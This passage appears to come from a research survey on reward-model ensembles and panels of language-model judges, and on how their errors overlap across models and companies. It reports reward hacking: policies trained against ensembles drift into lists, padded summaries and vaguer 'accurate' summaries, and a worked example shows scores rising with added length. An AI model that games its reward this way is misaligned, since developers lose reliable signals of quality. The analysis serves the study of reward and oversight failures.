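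A second audit used an exact check of answers to mathematics problems and tried every combination of five reward models. The language model was very weak, and only about 37 percent of the test problems had a correct answer among the 32 candidates. The mean of all five reward models chose a correct answer for 10 percent of problems, 2.8 percentage points more than the average for single models. None of the cautious or weighted rules did reliably better than the mean. This fits the identification limit, since a rule that uses only the scores can't subtract the error the models share. But with so few correct answers, the test could have missed a modest difference.

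They also tried choosing training prompts by disagreement. Over three training runs, this raised the score from a separate judge by 0.023 compared with choosing at random, with a 95 percent interval from −0.023 to 0.069. The result is too imprecise to show whether the method works. The formulas give some reason to doubt that it does, because disagreement reveals the errors that averaging already reduces.

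### What survived training against an ensemble

Eisenstein and colleagues also used reinforcement learning to train language models against ensembles of reward models. As in their best-of-n tests, ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than those whose members differed only in their fine-tuning seeds. When a single reward model was used, the training reward often rose while scores from a larger reward model, used for evaluation, fell. The same happened with many of the fine-tuning ensembles, but it happened with the pretraining ensembles only when the reward models were the smallest size.

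The first judge had been trained on the same preference data as the ensembles. The researchers therefore used a second judge, a version of Google's PaLM 2 that had not been trained on those data, and its ratings showed quality falling in more cases. The first judge had apparently shared some of the ensembles' errors, as a biased anchor would.

Even the ensembles from different pretraining runs agreed on some mistakes. Eisenstein and colleagues looked through the trained models' outputs by hand and found several patterns that the ensemble had not prevented:

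- Assistant models wrote about half of their answers in the form of lists. In the preference data, about 8 percent of the answers had that form, among those raters preferred and those they rejected alike.
- Summaries of posts became twice as long and copied longer passages from the original. Raters had preferred slightly longer summaries, but all of those were much shorter than the ones the trained model wrote.
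- Summaries that developers had trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers, since a summary that says little contains few errors.

These changes moved the outputs far outside anything in the preference data, and every member of the ensemble encouraged them. The researchers didn't have people judge whether each change made the outputs worse, and a list is not necessarily a bad answer. For factual accuracy, ensembles improved little on single reward models, and the researchers suspect that all the models rewarded the same simple strategy of writing less.

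Reward models in an ensemble tend to disagree most about close calls, and can agree on a wrong score for responses far from the training data. Suppose five reward models all learn the raters' mild preference for length, and each adds between 0.8 and 1.2 points for every extra hundred words. For a response 500 words longer than usual, they add between 4 and 6 points. Taking the ensemble's minimum score, or its mean minus the standard deviation, therefore still favours the longer response, and a language model can keep raising its score by adding words.

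### Different companies, similar mistakes

The members of those ensembles all had the same architecture, but recent measurements suggest that combining language models from different companies would still leave many shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models to more than 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent for guessing among the three wrong options. In a second set of 349 models, mostly on questions with ten options, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent for guessing. Models from the same company agreed more often, but more accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies and had different architectures. Goel and colleagues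 found the same trend among 130 models.

Some of this agreement can arise without a shared flaw, because some wrong options are more plausible than others. But a plausible wrong option affects a vote in the same way as any other shared error.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, calculated how much correlated errors weaken a panel of judges. Nine language models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, on 1,000 items each labelled by 100 people. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the panel equivalent to 2.2 independent judges, its effective number. When all nine gave the same answer, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, compared with about 0.02 percent for independent judges of the same accuracy. The three most correlated pairs each combined models from different families, and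 Claude and Gemini were the most correlated. Keeping only the best judge from each family lowered the effective number to 1.9. Having the judges reason step by step before answering also lowered it.

The panel also gained little from its size. On a test of choosing between two responses, it was right 92.7 percent of the time, compared with 95.5 percent for its best single member. Standard ways of weighting the votes closed at most 11 percent of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved, even when the weights came from the correct labels. A developer needs those labels to know which member is best, so the comparison with the best member partly supports having an anchor.

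People disagree on many of Kohli's items, and the majority view counted as correct, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable minority readings. This doesn't fully explain the shared errors, because the effective number was still only 2.7 on the 179 items where at least 80 percent of people agreed.

The judges in Kohli's panel are no longer current. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, 2026) tested three leading models of mid-2026 from three companies: GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5. Each chose the better of two responses 91 to 93 percent of the time. Their errors had a correlation of 0.56, which made the three equivalent to 1.4 independent judges, and they all made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. The errors of five much weaker open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.20.

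Wrong labels in the test could produce much of this pattern. When a label is wrong, every judge that picks the better response is marked as mistaken, so accurate judges seem to err together. This is another case of the anchor problem, with the benchmark's labels as the noisy anchor. Suppose three judges make independent errors on 4 percent of pairs, and 4 percent of the labels are wrong. Each judge then appears to be about 92 percent accurate, and their apparent errors have a correlation of 0.46, within Hossain and colleagues' 95 percent interval of 0.42 to 0.68. Under the same assumptions, the correlation between a strong judge and a weak one would be about 0.10, and they measured 0.07. Their own test of label noise covered only the weaker judges, which are wrong so often that a few bad labels make little difference.

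Bad labels are less likely to explain the correlated errors on a second dataset, which covers the safety of responses. The three leading judges matched its labels only 71 percent of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. If their errors were otherwise independent, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to produce those figures. It seems more likely that the three models apply a similar standard of safety that differs from the raters'.

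Hossain and colleagues found that mixing strong and weak judges gave the most independent errors. Adding the five open-weight models to six leading ones doubled the effective number of judges, from 1.9 to 3.8. On the first dataset, though, a majority vote of this mixed panel was right 91.5 percent of the time, compared with 93.3 percent for the three leading judges alone. Adding judges with more independent errors helps only if those judges are accurate enough. Average correlation can also mislead because, when errors affect only a subgroup of judges, it can fall while majority votes become less reliable. Hossain and colleagues recommend choosing the voting rule on a small set of examples with trusted labels, which serves as the anchor.

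Agreement among models is much better evidence that an answer is correct when they solve the problem themselves than when they judge the answer. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had four models from different companies solve each problem once, independently, and used their most common answer to choose among 12 solutions written by one of the models. This picked a correct solution for 56.7 percent of one year's problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. No method of choosing among those solutions could have done better, and taking the most common answer among the 12 scored 20 percentage points lower.

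The difference probably comes from the number of possible wrong answers. A competition problem has hundreds, so models that make different mistakes rarely give the same wrong answer. A judge or reward model comparing two responses has only one wrong choice, so any two that get the same comparison wrong will agree.

Liu also measured how often all four models gave the same wrong answer, a rate that no method based on their agreement can reduce. This never happened on 60 competition problems, though with so few problems the true rate could still be as high as 5 percent. The rate was 3.0 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions and 14.3 percent on a broader multiple-choice test. The panel's overall accuracy on those two tests was 37 and 46 percent, oddly low for models of this kind, so other settings might give different rates. The questions in all these tests were fixed in advance,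 but a language model in training can keep producing the kinds of response on which a panel is unanimously wrong, so the rate on its outputs could be much higher.
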